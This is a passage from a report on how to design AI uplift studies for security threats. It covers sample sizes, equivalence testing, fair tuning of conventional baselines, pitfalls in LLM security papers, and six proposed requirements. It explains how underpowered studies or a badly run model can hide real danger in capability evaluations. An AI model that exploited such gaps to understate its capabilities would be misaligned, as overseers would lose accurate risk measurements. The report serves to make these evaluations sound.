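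These choices have a large effect on the size of a study. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20 to 40 percent. Researchers would need roughly the following numbers to detect the difference:

| Significance threshold | Chance of detecting the effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 80 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 130 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 130 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 200 |

If researchers recruited 80 people per group and applied the stricter threshold, they would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting this doubling of attackers' success rate. A company could then report no significant uplift even though AI had made attackers twice as likely to succeed.

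The two positions are easier to reconcile if the threshold depends on the decision. Weak evidence of danger can justify more testing or temporary safeguards, because a company can reverse both if the alarm proves false. A general scientific claim that AI causes uplift should meet a stricter standard. Both Vaccaro and colleagues and the 33 guidelines recommend publishing the effect size and its margin of error, so readers can apply their own threshold.

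A claim that a model is safe needs a different test, because a study may fail to find a significant effect only because it was too small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide how much uplift would matter and then check whether their data rule it out. By that test, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives good evidence against a fivefold increase in novices' success but cannot rule out a doubling.

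Ruling out smaller effects takes many participants. If 20 percent of people succeed with or without AI, researchers need about 200 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points. A typical trial has about 110 participants in total, which is too few to rule out an increase of that size.

### Who should prepare each side?

Arp, Vaccaro, Gupta and their colleagues do not say who should tune the conventional tool. Vaccaro and colleagues list ways to strengthen the AI side, including training for participants, supporting software, extra computing, specialised versions of the model and repeated practice. They give no similar list for the people without AI, who get the resources normally available to them. A study that followed this advice could give one group weeks of practice with a model and the other group a search engine they had never learned to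 use well, so part of the measured uplift would come from the training.

The simplest remedy is to prepare both groups similarly. If participants practise with AI for 20 hours, the control group could spend 20 hours learning to search the literature or use conventional software. In a comparison between programs, researchers could give the AI team and the tool specialist the same number of working days. Researchers who want to represent attackers with no training should train neither group.

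An AI system's developers are a poor choice to tune the conventional tool it is compared with, because they may know less about that tool and they benefit if it performs badly. An independent specialist has neither problem, particularly if part of their pay depends on the tool's performance. Evaluators could also ask each tool's original developers to check the set-up, as NEUZZ's developers recommended after the dispute over its results.

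The specialist and the AI team also need the same rules about what they may learn from the test. Arp and colleagues warn that researchers can inflate a method's score by adjusting its settings on the test data, and this applies equally to conventional tools. Both sides should tune on data separate from the test data. If the attack allows attackers to adapt as they go, as professional password crackers do, both sides should be free to adapt.

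A comparison with a strong conventional tool is still unfair if the researchers run the AI badly. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) updated earlier work on research pitfalls to cover language models. It reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. None of the nine concerns the choice of baseline, but the list is meant to complement earlier ones such as Arp and colleagues'.

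Several of these pitfalls can make AI look less capable than it is. In 32 percent of the papers, researchers had probably or certainly used prompts that were too vague or not adapted to each model. In 33 percent, the input was probably or certainly too long for the model, so part of it had to be cut, which can remove the code containing the software flaw the model is supposed to find.

Training data can also make AI look better. In 65 percent of the papers, the model's training data probably or definitely included test answers or other information it would not normally have had. When Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to a model's training data, its score for detecting vulnerabilities rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A conventional fuzzer does not gain this advantage when people have already described a flaw online.

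The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model, a problem that ran throughout 74 percent of the papers. Evertz and colleagues showed why this matters by running the same hate-speech test on different versions of GPT-4. One version found 82 percent of the hateful posts and another found 41 percent. If a company names only the model family, readers cannot tell which version the uplift figure describes.

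### Six requirements

The following requirements combine published guidance with inferences from the studies covered so far.

1. Name the attacker, including the attacker's skills, money, time and tools. The same AI system can help a novice greatly and a specialist not at all. This is published guidance, and Amazon's criteria are the most detailed example.
2. Give both sides an equal budget of attempts, computing, money or working hours, and similar preparation. Otherwise, extra effort can look like an advantage of AI, as when PassGAN's contribution included billions of additional guesses. This is an inference.
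3. Have an independent specialist tune the conventional tools. Poor settings can make an ordinary AI system look exceptional. Arp and colleagues recommend comparisons with simple and conventional methods, but the choice of an independent specialist is an inference.
4. Run the AI competently, test it alone as well as with people, and report the exact version. A badly run model can hide a real danger. This is published guidance from Vaccaro and colleagues and from Evertz and colleagues.
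5. Report at least two baselines, one for the named attacker and one for a specialist with tuned tools, and say in advance which is the main one. Together they show whether AI increases the number of capable attackers or improves the best attacks. Choosing the main comparison in advance is published guidance, but requiring this pair of baselines is an inference.
6. Publish the success rates with and without AI beside any ratio, along with their margins of error. A ratio alone hides how often attackers succeed. This is published guidance from Vaccaro and colleagues.
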